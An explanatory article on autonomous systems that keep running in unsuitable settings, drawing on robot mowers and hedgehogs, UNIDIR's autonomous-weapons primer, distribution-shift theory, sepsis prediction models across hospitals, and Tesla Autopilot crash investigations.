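# Context-agnostic autonomous systems: why they can be used in unsuitable settings and how designers and operators can limit their use

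## What is a context-agnostic autonomous system?

A context-agnostic autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out its task wherever someone switches it on, whether or not the setting is suitable. This can be a problem wherever people leave a machine to do a task on its own, as with vehicles, ships, drones, weapons, medical software and AI agents. A simple example is a robotic lawn mower that cuts the grass the same way at midnight as at noon. It can injure hedgehogs at night, when they are out looking for food, because they curl up in danger instead of running away.

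Some German cities therefore ban robotic mowers only at night. Mainz prohibits their use from half an hour before sunset until half an hour after sunrise, but does not restrict it during the day (City of Mainz, *General ruling on the use of robotic lawnmowers remains in force*, 2026). Aachen introduced a ban with the same hours on 1 September 2026 because the mowers' own systems do not yet detect hedgehogs reliably, according to Stadt Aachen's *Igelschutz* (2026).

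Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, ran 18 models of robotic lawn mower at dead hedgehogs of four weight classes in three positions, for a total of 216 runs. No mower detected a hedgehog before touching it, not even the models with cameras or ultrasonic sensors, and none detected the youngest animals (under 200 grams) at all. After contact, some models never damaged a carcass, while others drove straight over it. Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, tried 19 models and recorded only one case of a mower detecting a carcass without touching it.

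Tests on carcasses show what the sensors detect, but not how often mowers injure live animals. DW's *Hedgehogs threatened by robot mowers, German activists warn* (2024) cites a study of 370 hedgehogs with mower cuts by the Leibniz Institute for Zoo and Wildlife Research. Almost half died, including those that were put down.

### Autonomy, setting and envelope

"Autonomous" is used here as Scharre (2015) defines it in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, an essay on military robots: a machine is autonomous if it can perform a task without human input once somebody has activated it. Scharre complains that people use the word for three separate things: how closely a human supervises the machine, how complex the machine is, and which decision it has taken over. These vary independently, so even a very simple machine can run without supervision. He also thinks it meaningless to call a machine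 autonomous without naming the task, since a self-driving car, for example, does the driving while a person still picks the destination.

The setting of a task includes its location, time, conditions and purpose, and the people nearby. Mainz's rule on mowing, for example, depends only on the time, not on the lawn, the mower or the owner.

The designer and the operator can each restrict the settings in which a system is used. The designer builds the system and decides what it can do and where anyone can switch it on. The operator uses it and sets its task each time. For a robot mower, the designer is the manufacturer and the operator is the garden owner. Which of them has to act makes a practical difference. The German article *Nachtfahrverbot für Mähroboter* describes a motion by the Green group in the Bundestag that would require every mower sold from 2027 to have a built-in lock against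 night use, however the owner configures it.

The operational envelope is the stated set of conditions within which the designer intends the system to work safely. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of specialists in verification and robotics, describes a pattern from software verification called an "assumption/guarantee" specification. It lists the properties that are assumed to hold and those that are guaranteed to hold after the system has run, provided the assumptions are met. The envelope is the set of assumptions. For a mower, it might be "a level lawn, in daylight, with no animals or people on it", and the guarantee might be "short grass and no injuries".

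A specification like that guarantees a result only if its assumption holds. It doesn't specify whether the machine will stop or keep running if the assumption fails. A context-agnostic system is one that keeps running in that case, with no guarantee about the result.

### The argument about agnostic machines

The description of such machines as "agnostic" appears in UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017). UNIDIR is the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. In 2016 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon, had set up a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, and UNIDIR wrote a primer to help that group with its concepts. The passage on agnostic machines takes up two paragraphs of it. Laid out as an argument, it has four steps:

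1. An autonomous system, whatever AI architecture it runs on, has no preferences about where or when people use it, or about who uses it.
2. So it attempts its task regardless of the environment.
3. So people can use it in any situation, though perhaps they ought not to.
4. Confidence measures do not change this. A designer can make a system report how sure it is of what it has detected, or of being in the right environment, but humans choose how much uncertainty to accept before anything happens.

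On the last point, UNIDIR adds that nobody can rely on the system to correct its users, because the users set its margin of error.

Limits on use therefore have to come from people. The UNIDIR passage implies this without stating it, since the "ought" in step 3 can only apply to whoever deploys the machine, and step 4 emphasises human choice. Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, comes closer to stating it in an interview with Conn (2016), in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*. Roff borrows what the British defence ministry calls the Empty Hangar Problem: nobody expects to walk into a hangar and find that the autonomous aircraft has gone to war by itself, because people decide to use these systems. Roff also argues that a commander who owes a duty of care in each attack cannot hand that duty to something that is not a moral agent.

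Roff's reason differs from UNIDIR's and would still hold if the technology changed. If someone built a weapon that refused unsuitable missions, step 2 would be false of that weapon, but the commander would still have the duty.

### Testing the steps

"Can use it in any situation" may mean either that people can switch the system on anywhere or that it can perform well anywhere. The earlier steps support only the first reading. The fact that a mower will start at midnight doesn't show how well it will mow a lawn with hedgehogs on it. UNIDIR evidently intends the first reading, because it warns in the next paragraph that widening a system's area of application may be highly unstable (the live environment can drift away from the training environment, a problem called distribution shift). Still, the two readings are easy to confuse, and a buyer who hears that a system "can be used anywhere" will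 probably take it as a claim about performance.

Even the first reading is too broad, because "any situation" would include the bottom of a pond, where a mower cannot work. UNIDIR can fairly claim only that the machine will not stop itself from operating in an unsuitable setting.

The larger gap is between steps 1 and 2. A system that has no preferences will not necessarily attempt its task in every environment. A fuse, for example, has no preferences about where it is installed, but it stops working when the current rises too high, because its designer chose a strip of metal that would melt and break the circuit.

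Safety rules require a robotic mower's blades to stop when something lifts or tilts its body. In some of the collisions with hedgehog carcasses that Rasmussen and colleagues filmed, the mower rode up over the hedgehog and the blades stopped within seconds, leaving a few cut spines or no damage. In other collisions the blades kept turning, and the injuries ranged up to disembowelment and one partial decapitation. The sensor can stop the blades without the mower having any preferences, but it responds to lift, which is only a rough sign that an animal is underneath.

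The argument from step 1 to step 2 needs the premise that nothing in the system's construction makes its operation depend on whether the setting is suitable. With that premise, step 2 follows. The premise about preferences then only rules out one possible source of restraint, an objection by the machine itself. Even a machine with preferences might operate in settings it disliked, just as many people go where their employer sends them despite disliking it. It is open to question whether UNIDIR's 2017 claim about preferences still holds for current AI models, but the repaired argument does not depend on it.

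UNIDIR could make the claim about preferences of every autonomous system then in existence, but the premise about construction is true of only some designs, so someone has to check it for each machine and each feature of its setting. A mower may respond to being lifted but not to darkness. Some manufacturers already sell mowers with a function that stops them at night, and those mowers are no longer agnostic about the time of day, though they may be about everything else. Strictly, a context-agnostic system has no check on whether its setting is suitable. Most real machines have a few checks, so it is useful to ask which features of the setting they cover.

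Step 4 has a related problem, because "agnostic" has changed meaning by that point. UNIDIR is right that the system is agnostic about whether the required uncertainty figure is 10 or .001, since a human picks the number. But a drone that lands whenever its confidence falls below the chosen number is no longer agnostic about its environment, even though it is still agnostic about what the number should be, because there are now environments in which it will not attempt the task. A working confidence threshold therefore defeats step 2 for that machine and those environments. However, UNIDIR warns that a failsafe may not function if the machine cannot determine its own uncertainty.

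The conclusion still holds in a slightly different form. A machine will reliably stop where it should only if someone has worked out where that is. The fuse, the lift sensor and the confidence threshold are limits that people chose and built into the machine, while Mainz's night-time ban is a limit that people chose and left outside it. Other limits arise by accident. UNIDIR, in a separate discussion of reliability, gives the example of a laptop that will not start because its owner left it in the sun and the battery drained. Such a limit will match the unsuitable settings only by luck, so nobody should rely on it.

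### Unreliability, misuse and versatility

The mower that runs at midnight is working as it always does, so it is not malfunctioning. UNIDIR treats reliability as consistency, meaning that a system keeps performing as past experience leads people to expect. It separates this from predictability, which is knowing with high probability what a system will do at a given time, and notes that a system can be very predictable and highly unreliable. A context-agnostic machine can be both reliable and predictable. In the wrong setting, its reliability increases the harm, since a mower that runs every night will hurt more hedgehogs than one that breaks down every other night. More testing and better parts will make a machine more reliable, but they won't make it respond to its context.

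In deliberate misuse, an operator knows a system's authorised purpose and departs from it. UNIDIR's primer gives several examples, including someone turning a laser authorised only for defence against incoming threats on other objects, or modifying a less-than-lethal weapon to kill. The garden owner who runs a mower after dark usually isn't misusing it deliberately. The machine is quiet, and Rasmussen and colleagues point out in their later tests that running it after sunset is convenient for residents. Context-agnosticism makes both cases possible, because the mower or the laser behaves in the same way whatever the user's purpose. The remedies differ, because a clear warning may be enough for a careless owner but will do little to stop a malicious one.

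Context-agnosticism is hardest to distinguish from a desirable property, the ability to work well in many settings. Farrell and colleagues list two forms of this ability among the properties engineers should want. Adaptability is a system's ability to adapt itself to different work scenarios, environments and conditions. Robustness is its ability to keep functioning, perhaps at a lower level of service, when a part fails or the input is wrong, including when a change in the environment caused the wrong input. A robust system and a context-agnostic one can look identical from outside because both keep operating when conditions change. They differ in whether the result is still acceptable, which an observer may not find out until afterwards.

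A system can be both adaptable and context-agnostic. Suppose a manufacturer perfects a mower that recognises hedgehogs and steers round them. Lawns at midnight are now a suitable setting for that mower, so its envelope is wider. Outside the wider envelope, it may carry on exactly as before, for example on a lawn with a sleeping toddler if it recognises only hedgehogs. A demonstration that a machine is versatile therefore does not show whether it will stop at the boundary of its envelope.

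### The landmine as the limiting case

A landmine has almost no capabilities beyond those its task requires. UNIDIR describes it as a device with "if this, do that" logic, often a pressure plate that sets off the charge at a particular weight, and notes that a mine does not "decide" whether to detonate. A soldier's boot and a farmer's boot give it the same input, whether during the war or twenty years after it.

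People disagree about whether the mine is autonomous. Some say it is, because no human controls the moment of detonation. UNIDIR puts it at the automated end of the scale. Scharre notes that many people would call it merely "automatic", though it fits his simplest definition of autonomy because it does its task without human input once armed. Whatever the label, the mine shows that a system can be completely context-agnostic without intelligence or software. The people who lay, map and clear it have to account for everything about the setting that should affect whether it explodes, such as who is walking there and whether the war is over.

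Whether a system is context-agnostic is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Scharre compares the mine with a toaster. Both use a very simple mechanical switch and run with no human in the loop once activated, but their risks are radically different because their tasks are. Switching on a toaster in the wrong room does little harm.

As with the fuse, a mine that depends on a battery stops working when the battery runs out, without having any preferences. Some rules on mines require this kind of feature.

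## Why does such a system carry on in the wrong setting?

A landmine takes no account of its setting because nobody gave it a rule about settings. Many newer machines learn their main task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Ordinary training does not reward a model for stopping in an unfamiliar place, so a model trained on thousands of lawns learns how to mow but not where to stop. A model that does well in one setting can therefore do badly in another, sometimes with no sign of trouble in its inputs or output.

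### Training on one distribution

Suppose a designer wants a mower to recognise animals. The designer collects camera images and labels each one "animal" or "no animal". A loss function scores each of the model's answers, for example 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, and the designer then adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss as low as possible. The images and their labels come from a distribution P, in which some kinds of image are common, some are rare and some never occur. In use, the images come from another distribution, Q. A difference between P and Q is called a distribution shift. If the designer took every photograph by day and the owner mows at midnight, the model's errors in the dark never counted towards the loss, so training did nothing to reduce them.

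There is a limit to how much worse the model can do on Q. Write R(P) and R(Q) for its average loss, or risk, on each distribution. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then

|R(P) − R(Q)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The proof is short. When every loss is 0 or 1, the risk is just the probability of the event "the model is wrong", and by definition no event's probability can differ by more than the distance. For losses in between, the same holds for the event "the loss is greater than t", whatever t is, and averaging that event's probability over all t from 0 to 1 gives the risk.

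So a model that is wrong 2% of the time on P, with a distance of 0.05, would be wrong at most 7% of the time on Q. Designers can rarely use this bound. According to the survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), the total variation distance tends to be very large and is hard to estimate from finite samples. Photographs taken at noon and at midnight may have nothing in common, in which case the distance is 1 and the bound allows any error rate. The distance would also be 1 if the two sets of pictures differed only by a date stamp in the corner, which might not affect the model. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) notes that the distance covers every possible event, while a designer only needs to know about the errors of the models under consideration.

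Theorists therefore often use a narrower distance, which is the largest change between the two settings in how often any two models of the chosen type disagree. The bound then needs an extra term, the lowest combined error that any single model of that type could achieve across both settings. Calculating this term requires correct labels from the new setting, and a designer who has those labels can test the model on them directly.

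A large distance removes the guarantee but does not show that a model will fail, so somebody has to test it. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested robot-control models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It varied seven factors, including the lighting, the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting position and the wording of the instruction. Success fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, and the models were most sensitive to the viewpoint and the starting position. Rewording the instruction made little difference, but this is not evidence of robustness, because further experiments showed that the models tended to ignore the instruction completely.

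A newer model, described in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), succeeded in 69.7% of the same benchmark's tests. It succeeded in 88.1% of the tests with sensor noise, but in only 9.8% of those with a moved camera. An operator who knew only the overall figure might expect the model to work with a moved camera. The model gives no warning, because it outputs a movement for any image it receives.

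### When the targets become rare

A detector can also become nearly useless without getting any worse at telling targets from other objects. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 95% of targets and 1% of other objects, and it examines 100,000 objects in each of two settings. The settings differ only in their base rate, the share of objects that are targets.

| | Half of the objects are targets | One object in 1,000 is a target |
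|---|---|---|
| Targets | 50,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 47,500 | 95 |
| False alarms | 500 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 99.0% | 8.7% |
| Share of all objects misjudged | 3.0% | 1.0% |

If a fraction b of the objects are targets, the share of alarms that are correct is 0.95b / (0.95b + 0.01(1 − b)). This share is below one half when fewer than one object in 96 is a target.

The last row of the table shows an improvement by the measure used in training: the detector's average loss fell from 3.0% to 1.0%, well within the bound (the distance between the two settings is 0.499). It fell because average loss counts every mistake equally, and nearly all the objects in the second setting are easy non-targets. An operator who fires at whatever sets off the alarm cares much more that only 8.7% of alarms are real targets. A detector that never raised an alarm would have an even lower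 average loss in the second setting, because it would misjudge only 0.1% of the objects.

A detector that judges objects one at a time cannot detect the change, because each target and each non-target looks just as it did before. Somebody counting the alarms would notice, because the share of objects that trigger one falls from 48% to about 1%. The designer can make the detector more cautious, but it will then miss more targets. The right amount of caution depends on the base rate, which somebody has to supply.

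### One input, two right answers

Two settings can also give a machine the same sensor readings but call for different actions. UNIDIR mentions the Super aEgis 2, a weapon that uses infrared sensors to lock onto a human-sized target up to two kilometres away. A soldier and a farmer can both fit that description. Similarly, a satellite-guided bomb aimed at fixed coordinates hits whatever is there when it arrives, whether that is a tank or a bus that has since parked in its place.

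If two settings produce the same sensor reading, a rule that uses only that reading must respond the same way in both. If firing is right in the first setting and wrong in the second, the rule is wrong in one of them. Choosing at random does not solve this problem. A weapon that fires with probability p makes a mistake with probability 1 − p in the first setting and p in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so the weapon is wrong at least half the time in at least one setting.

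A weaker form of the argument still applies when the readings differ slightly. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) includes a lemma about guessing which of two distributions some data came from. For at least one of the two, any method guesses wrong with probability at least ½(1 − TV), where TV is again the total variation distance. If the distance between the readings is 0.2, this probability is at least 40%.

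Taking more readings may help. For n independent readings, the distance is at most √(n × KL / 2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. With a divergence of 0.01, the error is at least 46% for one reading and at least 25% for 50. If the divergence is zero, more readings don't help. The readings must also be independent, so a thousand video frames of one farmer don't count as a thousand readings.

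This affects how to read the risk bound, where P and Q were distributions of inputs together with their right answers. A designer who compares only the inputs may find no shift, even though every right answer has changed. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives a version of the bound with one term for the distance between the inputs and another for the difference between the right answers. The second term is the dangerous one here, and methods that flag unfamiliar inputs cannot detect it because all the inputs are familiar.

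More training on data from the same sensor will not help a machine distinguish settings that produce identical readings. It needs another source of information, such as a clock, a map or a message from headquarters, or else a person has to decide where to switch it on. An AI agent can have the same problem, because a real server and a practice one may send it identical text.

Some of the missing information is hard to capture with sensors. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) argue that engineers may need to count ethical, legal and social factors as part of a system's environment. In their healthcare example, recognising from observations that a patient needs help is a different problem from deciding which help is best and who else should be involved. They also point out that engineers often verify a system against a model of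 its environment, and that they cannot model features they do not know about. This is a particular problem when someone uses the system in a setting it was not designed for.

### Prediction models moved between hospitals

Hospitals are a good source of evidence because patients' records later show who fell ill. The best-known case concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital software, released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model automatically scores each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a cut-off.

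*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The study measured the model's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan figure was 0.63. At a cut-off score of 6, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis.

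Part of the gap may come from how the researchers tested the model, not from the new hospital. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The study therefore shows that the model was a poor guide for Michigan's doctors, but not how much of the problem came from using it in a new hospital.

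According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, external validations of Epic's first sepsis model found values ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can fine-tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). For comparison, they set the cut-off at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

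| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarms among patients without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of alerts that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but a cut-off that suits one site does not necessarily suit another. Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, and would have caught fewer with Emory's cut-off of 37.

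The table also shows that error rates vary between sites, so the fixed rates in the detector example are a simplification. Sepsis is rarest at MetroHealth, so on base rates alone its alerts should be the least reliable. They are more reliable than Michigan's because MetroHealth's false-alarm rate is much lower. With Michigan's false-alarm rate of 17%, only about 6% of MetroHealth's alerts would be correct. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at spotting sepsis present on arrival than sepsis that develops in hospital, and that the specialist centres in Michigan and Oregon treat more complicated patients. Every site had fine-tuned the model, so they could not tell how it would perform without fine-tuning. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

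In *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026) tested a change of setting more directly. They trained one model on intensive-care records from Boston and another on records from Amsterdam, then tried each on the other city's patients. On Boston patients, the Boston model had an AUROC of 0.83 (a figure from the model's original paper) and the Amsterdam model had 0.60. On Amsterdam patients, the Amsterdam model scored 0.89 and the Boston model 0.77.

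Their figures also show the effect of the base rate. Positive labels made up 8.82% of the hourly records in Boston but only 0.55% in Amsterdam. The Amsterdam model ranked patients in its own city very well, but 2.1% of its alarms there were correct. In Boston, it ranked patients little better than chance, but 13% of its alarms were correct. The reliability of an alarm depended more on the city than on how well the model ranked patients, even though Tan and colleagues had chosen a new alarm threshold for each combination of model and city.

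Some of the loss came from differences in how the hospitals' data were recorded, which is part of a model's setting along with the patients. Urea nitrogen, a blood measurement, was missing for 86.5% of the Amsterdam data but only 0.5% of the Boston data, and the Amsterdam records gave ages only in bands to protect privacy.

Training on both cities' data together helped, with an AUROC of 0.75 in Boston and 0.84 in Amsterdam, but the local model still scored higher in each city. A model could instead keep learning after a hospital installs it. However, it would soon differ from the system that people tested, a problem that UNIDIR raises about weapons and that applies equally here.

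Some models perform well in a new setting. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested a sepsis model from Duke Health, a university health system, on about 205,000 encounters in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 across four sites.

How well a model transfers between two sites can also depend on the direction of the move. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* compared models from three Dutch hospitals. At Maasstad, the model from OLVG had an AUROC only 0.3 percentage points below that of Maasstad's own model. At OLVG, Maasstad's model fell 5 points short of the local one. The paper's explanation is that OLVG's patients include the kinds of patient found at Maasstad. The total variation distance between two hospitals is the same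 in both directions, so it could not have predicted which move would go badly. Checking whether the training data covered the patients in the new setting is more useful.

### Why confidence stays high

Models often don't give lower probabilities in unsuitable settings, so their output doesn't warn users. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a model that predicts which thyroid cancers will resist radioiodine treatment. The model still ranked patients from a new location well by risk, with an AUROC close to 0.90, but only about 61 cases of resistance occurred for every 100 that its probabilities implied.

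The septic shock model's predictions were even further off. Tan and colleagues report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for shock, 0 for none). On Amsterdam patients, it was 0.006 for the local model and 0.146 for the Boston model. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 8 and 38 percentage points. Since shock was rare in Amsterdam, most of the Boston model's error must have come from high risks given to patients who never had shock.

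A model can give poor probabilities even without being moved to a new setting. *Development and Validation of a Mixture-of-Experts–Based Model for Postoperative In-Hospital Mortality Risk* exchanged models between two databases of surgical patients and found that they ranked patients well but gave poor probabilities in both. The probabilities had been about as poor on each model's own patients, so the exchange did not cause the problem.

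A model can be overconfident in a new setting partly because its confidence is based on its training data. When it reports a 90% chance of illness, it is estimating how often similar patients in that data were ill. If the same signs accompany illness less often in a new hospital, the estimate is too high there, and the model has no way to detect the error.

A model's arithmetic can produce a confident answer for an input unlike anything in its training data. Epic's first sepsis model was a logistic regression. A model of this kind multiplies each of a patient's measurements by a weight, adds the results to get a total z, and converts z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A total of 2 gives 88%. A total of 20 gives 99.9999998%, even if no patient in the training data had a total near 20. The formula measures how far an input lies from the dividing line between yes and no, and an input can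 be far from that line because it is a very clear case or because it is unlike the training data. Many neural networks behave like this too, since a common type becomes linear far from the data.

Epic's second version is built from decision trees, which do not extrapolate in this way. A tree sorts patients by cut-offs, so it puts a patient with an absurdly high reading in the same group as those with the highest readings in the training data and assigns that group's probability. The confidence therefore stays the same however far the reading is above the training data.

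Training does not correct a model's behaviour in unsuitable settings, because the loss depends only on examples from the training distribution, P. Suppose a robotic mower's model can output only "animal" or "no animal", with no option for "too dark to tell". A black image may lack the features the model treats as evidence of an animal, so the model may output "no animal" with 99% confidence. A failsafe that stops the blades when confidence falls below 90% would then not trigger, and the blades would keep turning.

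## How do systems end up in settings that do not suit them?

A mower may run in the dark because its owner started it after sunset, or because the owner started it in the afternoon and it was still running when the light went. In the first case the owner chose the wrong time, while in the second the time was suitable but the conditions changed. Systems also end up in unsuitable settings because somebody repurposes them, connects them to other equipment or steals them. The person who could have prevented the problem differs between these cases, even though the machine may behave identically in all of them.

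### Who or what changes

An operator can switch a system on in an unsuitable setting because they don't know the conditions it was designed for, ignore them, or trust the system too much. UNIDIR cites research suggesting that people tend to over-trust or under-trust automated systems, and warns that soldiers who are overconfident in an autonomous weapon may use it in dangerous ways.

Conditions can also change after someone correctly decides to switch a system on, especially if the system moves. UNIDIR doesn't regard mobility as a problem in itself, but points out that in a war the place where a weapon strikes may differ drastically from the place where someone launched it. The weapon may therefore encounter a distribution shift after launch, whether or not its model is still learning. UNIDIR also mentions guidance systems that let weapons go longer without communications, and power sources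 that let them loiter longer. Both give the surroundings more time to change. Someone who launches a fire-and-forget missile has to judge the setting for the whole flight before launch.

A system may not need new hardware to serve a new purpose. The same machine can serve a different one after someone changes its settings, so an inspector who examines only the hardware can't tell which purpose it will serve. UNIDIR goes further and says that offensive and defensive systems are physically identical, and that one becomes the other when somebody modifies the conditions under which it may engage. Its examples of defensive systems include C-RAM, which destroys incoming rockets and mortar rounds that match a programmed set of signatures. "Identical" is too strong as a general claim, since many defensive weapons can't reach far enough to be much use in an attack. In other cases the hardware does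 change. Drones began as surveillance platforms, and militaries armed them later. Fitting a missile to a drone at least gives somebody a reason to ask whether the original tests still apply, whereas a changed setting may pass unnoticed.

Combining systems can create a capability that none of them had alone. For example, one drone might look for people and report their coordinates, while a separate launcher fires at any coordinates it receives. Together they can select and attack a target, which neither can do alone. Each designer may have tested their own product properly without anyone testing the pair. UNIDIR sees a possible loophole, because a rule on autonomous weapons might not cover components that each fall short of the definition. It also gives the example of a self-driving supply convoy. An army would reasonably want the convoy to be able to defend itself, but adding a gun to a mobile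 machine with sensors could create a weapon system that nobody had classed as one.

Finally, the system may change hands. UNIDIR expects small systems with widely available civilian components to spread to terrorists and other malicious groups, even if states regulate them. An adversary might also modify a weapon to attack targets outside its normal set.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that combines cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a "Level 2" system on SAE International's scale of driving automation, so the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over. A driving feature's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is designed to work in. Autopilot's ODD was limited-access highways, where vehicles join and leave by ramps and nothing crosses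 the road, but drivers could also switch it on elsewhere.

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit the side of a semitrailer that was turning across a divided highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that can recommend changes but not order them, investigated the crash. In 2017 it recommended that carmakers build in safeguards to limit automated driving systems to the conditions they had designed them for. According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, it also asked federal agencies to verify that these safeguards existed, and asked carmakers to monitor drivers' engagement more effectively.

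A very similar crash happened on 1 March 2019 in Delray Beach, Florida. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes how a Tesla on Autopilot went under a semitrailer, which sheared off the car's roof. The driver died. The five-mile stretch of road had about 34 intersections and private driveways, according to Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020). Tesla concluded that Autopilot had not treated the truck as a threat because the company had designed it for roads without crossing traffic.

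The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It also found that Tesla contributed by designing a system that let the driver disengage from driving and by failing to limit its use to the conditions it was meant for. According to the copy of the report held by the AI Incident Database, the road was outside Autopilot's operational design domain, and the federal road-safety regulator had no way to verify that carmakers had installed suitable safeguards.

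Restricting Autopilot to suitable highways would not have prevented every crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) covers a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. The car was on a multi-lane highway with exit ramps, the kind of road Autopilot was meant for, when it steered into the paved triangle between the main lanes and an exit and hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph. The NTSB blamed the system's limitations and the driver's lack of response, which was probably due to a game on his phone. It also criticised Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver.

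The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator that can seek recalls, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 crashes at emergency scenes. It published its results in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). It reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use, and sorted them as follows.

| Finding | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
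|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | – |
| The driver apparently turned off Autosteer by accident while cruise control stayed on | 111 | – |
| The car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| The evidence was indeterminate | 131 | 4 |
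| Autopilot was unrelated or not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | – |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

The total is therefore not a count of crashes that Autopilot caused. NHTSA's concerns centred on the first three rows, which cover 467 crashes. The figures also do not show how many crashes happened outside Autopilot's ODD, because NHTSA sorted the crashes by what happened, not by whether the road was suitable. Some clearly resemble the Florida cases. In July 2023, for example, a Tesla in Warrenton, Virginia, was travelling at highway speed on a rural road with cross traffic when it hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer.

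The investigation gives stronger evidence about the drivers. For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The estimate was at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 in which it was at least ten. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Many of these drivers had met Autopilot's requirements for showing that they were engaged.

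NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an industry outlier because it combined weak checks on drivers with loose limits on where and how they could use the system. Autosteer switched off when drivers tried to adjust the steering, while the other systems that NHTSA tested paused and then resumed. NHTSA thought switching off could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" could lead them to trust the system too much.

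These findings don't give a crash rate. Tesla largely receives data only on crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or similar device, and airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes. NHTSA can say that attentive drivers would have avoided many of the crashes, but its figures don't show whether driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 vehicles in the US with Autopilot. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily. The remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent and could suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update also added checks when Autosteer was used outside controlled-access highways, according to a passage of the remedy quoted by Teslarati,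 a news site that covers Tesla. It did not confine Autosteer to those highways, although NTSB had recommended this in 2017.

NHTSA soon doubted that the update was enough and opened a new inquiry in April 2024. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) describes the inquiry, which covers use in environments the system is not designed for. It cites 20 crashes and the agency's preliminary tests of updated cars. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could readily reverse it. An optional safeguard is least likely to help with the drivers who most need it, since they can leave it off. Digital Trends' timeline, which runs to October 2026, lists the inquiry's opening but no outcome.

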